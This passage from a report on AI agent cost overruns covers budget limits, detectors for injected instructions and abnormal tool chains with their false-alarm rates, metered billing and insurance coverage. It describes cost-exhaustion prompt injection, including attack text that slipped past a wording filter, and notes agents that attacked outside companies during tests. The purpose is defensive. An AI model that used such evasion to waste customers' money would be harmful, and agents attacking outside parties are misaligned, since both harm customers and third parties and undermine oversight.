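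A cost limit also has to act before the money is spent. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending from 21 open-source projects. In the most expensive case, one user reported an unintended bill of about $2,150. Khan found that existing safeguards tend to detect an overrun only after the agent has made the call that caused it. Khan chose projects partly because they had reported overruns, so the cases show that overruns recur in many projects but not how common they are.

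Khan's alternative sets aside the estimated cost of each call in advance and refuses the call if the budget can't cover it. The estimates have to be cautious, and the default method set aside four to six times what calls cost, so an agent may have to stop with money still in its budget. Some reasoning models can still exceed the estimate by using more hidden tokens than it allows for.

A budget can also fail when one agent hands work to several others, because each may check the balance before any of them has paid. In Khan's test of this situation, agents using a simple counter overspent in all 30 trials, but they never overspent when the counter made them take turns.

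A provider can also compare costs across thousands of tasks, which a single customer can't do. Suppose a skill runs in 10,000 tasks a day, and the standard deviation of a task's cost is three times the average. A single task that costs triple the average would be unremarkable. But if the tasks are independent, the skill's daily average cost per task should vary by only about 3%, so a tripled average would be unmistakable. The provider could automatically pause the skill until someone had checked it, and only the skill's users would be affected.

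### Detecting abnormal tool chains

Researchers have proposed detectors that learn normal tool use and flag departures from it. Almost all of a provider's traffic is normal, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. In the earlier example, the provider's agents did 10 million tasks a day, and about 300 injections succeeded. A detector with the same false-alarm rate as the growth alarm, 2 in 1,050, would interrupt about 19,000 normal tasks a day, more than 60 for every successful injection.

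The rates for more elaborate detectors are much higher. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained several on records of agents' tool calls. On the main set, the detector with the fewest false alarms caught 93% of attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7% of normal ones. On a second set, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the same type of detector caught 64% and wrongly flagged 27%.

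Zavrak's detectors needed the text of the tool calls. Detectors given only tool names, response lengths and similar details ranked an attacked session as more suspicious than a normal one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the attacks in those records mostly changed what the tools received or returned, not which tools the agent called. An exploit that wastes tokens can have harmless-looking text and still produce an abnormal number of calls, so simple counts may work better against it than Zavrak's results suggest.

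Timing is a more serious obstacle, because Zavrak's detectors classify a session only after it has ended, when the tokens have already been used. A warning could still protect the next customer if the provider acted on it quickly.

*TraceAegis* (2025) describes a system that learns the usual steps of an agent's work and checks new tool chains against them. The system did better at this checking than general-purpose language models, including on an agent that sorts patients at a clinic. Zavrak notes that it needs labelled templates for each scenario. Those are practical to provide for a clinic's agent but much harder for a general assistant whose users ask for something different every day.

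Other detectors scan tool results for hidden instructions. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that they wrongly flagged from 0% to over 90% of harmless results. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30% of harmless tool results in one set of tasks. It would have stopped 69% of those tasks, because one false alarm is enough to stop a whole task. Even a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of results would stop about a third of tasks with 40 results, if its mistakes were independent.

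A few of the detectors flagged almost no harmless inputs, but this is useful only if they also catch attacks. Zhou and colleagues tried a filter that looks for unusual wording, and the text in their cost attack stayed within the range of ordinary tool descriptions.

| Method | What it checks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Growth alarm, Zhang and colleagues | Sudden growth of the prompt | 0.2% of runs |
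| Learned detector, Zavrak, main records | Text of tool calls | 7% of sessions |
| Same type of detector, second records | Text of tool calls | 27% of sessions |
| An earlier detector that Zavrak cites | Records of agent activity | 66.7% of normal data |
| Injection scanners, *Passing the Test You Trained On* | Text that tools return | 0% to over 90% of results |

A provider with false-alarm rates like most of these would do less harm by pausing a task to ask the customer whether to continue than by ending it.

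### When customers pay for every token

Metered pricing moves the loss to customers, at first. Suppose the illustrative provider billed $2 for every $1 of cost. The uncapped exploit would add $60 to the bill of each of the 200,000 affected customers, or $12 million in total. The provider's costs would rise by $6 million, so on paper it would make $6 million from the attack.

The provider probably wouldn't keep all of that. If it refunded half of the extra charges, it would break even, and if it refunded all of them, it would lose the same $6 million as under a flat price. Some customers might refuse to pay or dispute the charge with their bank, which would have much the same effect as a refund. Others might leave. A customer who normally pays $20 a month and costs $10 to serve contributes $120 a year, so losing 5% of those affected would cost it $1.2 million a year.

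Customers might also struggle to prove they deserve a refund, because a hijacked agent's bill looks like ordinary use. The provider would have to check its own records for a skill or page that many unusual bills have in common. Cursor's refunds in 2025 followed confusion about its new prices, so they don't show how a provider would handle hijacked agents.

Customers may not notice the problem in time to stop it themselves. In two successful attacks that Dong and Lu timed, the task took only about 24 and 56 seconds longer than usual. A chat window might show the extra tool calls, but a scheduled task can run without showing its owner anything, leaving evidence only in logs and usage records.

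A spending alert helps only if someone reads it and acts, so a hard stop is safer for an agent that works unattended. According to Khan, Amazon's Bedrock service, which sells access to several companies' models, can automatically cut off a session that passes its budget. It can't set separate budgets for agents within a session, or one budget across providers.

The default spending limit matters because many customers will never change it. Some businesses will still prefer an unlimited setting, like the one for Anthropic's paid credits, because a hard limit may halt legitimate work worth far more than the tokens.

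### Would insurance pay?

Some insurers exclude losses caused by AI, but most of the market hasn't said clearly whether it covers them, according to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings*. The finding comes from a September 2026 report for which Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND read insurers' regulatory filings. When a policy doesn't mention AI, the customer and the insurer may have to argue after the loss about wording that predates AI agents.

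Explicit exclusions are becoming more common. The law firm Fenwick describes insurers narrowing AI cover in cyber policies and in the policies that technology companies buy against errors in their services, sometimes through revised definitions that a customer could easily overlook. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) reports that insurers have also begun to set sub-limits, which are lower maximum payments for AI-related losses. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Hinton (2026) reports that Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to help insurers price AI risk, said insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Kenneally has a commercial interest in the subject, but Fenwick also describes cover narrowing.

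The answer also varies between insurers. *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the analytics firm CyberCube drew up a grid of six kinds of AI event and eleven kinds of policy, and left every square blank for each insurer to fill in. Policies may soon change again, as MSIG and QBE are among the insurers reviewing theirs after AI developers disclosed that their agents had attacked outside companies during tests (Claims Journal, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, 2026).

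Some companies sell insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. The personal blog tianpan.co (2026), a weaker source, lists new AI cover from Cowbell, Coalition and Axa XL, and reports that a handful of insurers cover prompt injection by name. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Munich Re and several startups offer separate AI liability policies with limits of $2 million to $50 million.

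The $6 million case would fit within the larger of those limits, but such a policy might not pay. Liability insurance normally covers what a company owes to other people, whereas a flat-rate provider's loss is its own computing bill. For metered customers, a loss of $60 each is probably too small to justify a claim. The earlier comparison of insurance products also found that most policies don't mention attacks that run up computing costs.

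Some insurance policies may also cover a loss only if there was an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* advises companies to ask whether they are still covered if their own AI causes a loss and nobody can find an attacker. A provider could face that question if it traced a jump in its costs to a hidden sentence that a website's owner had written only to keep AI readers away.
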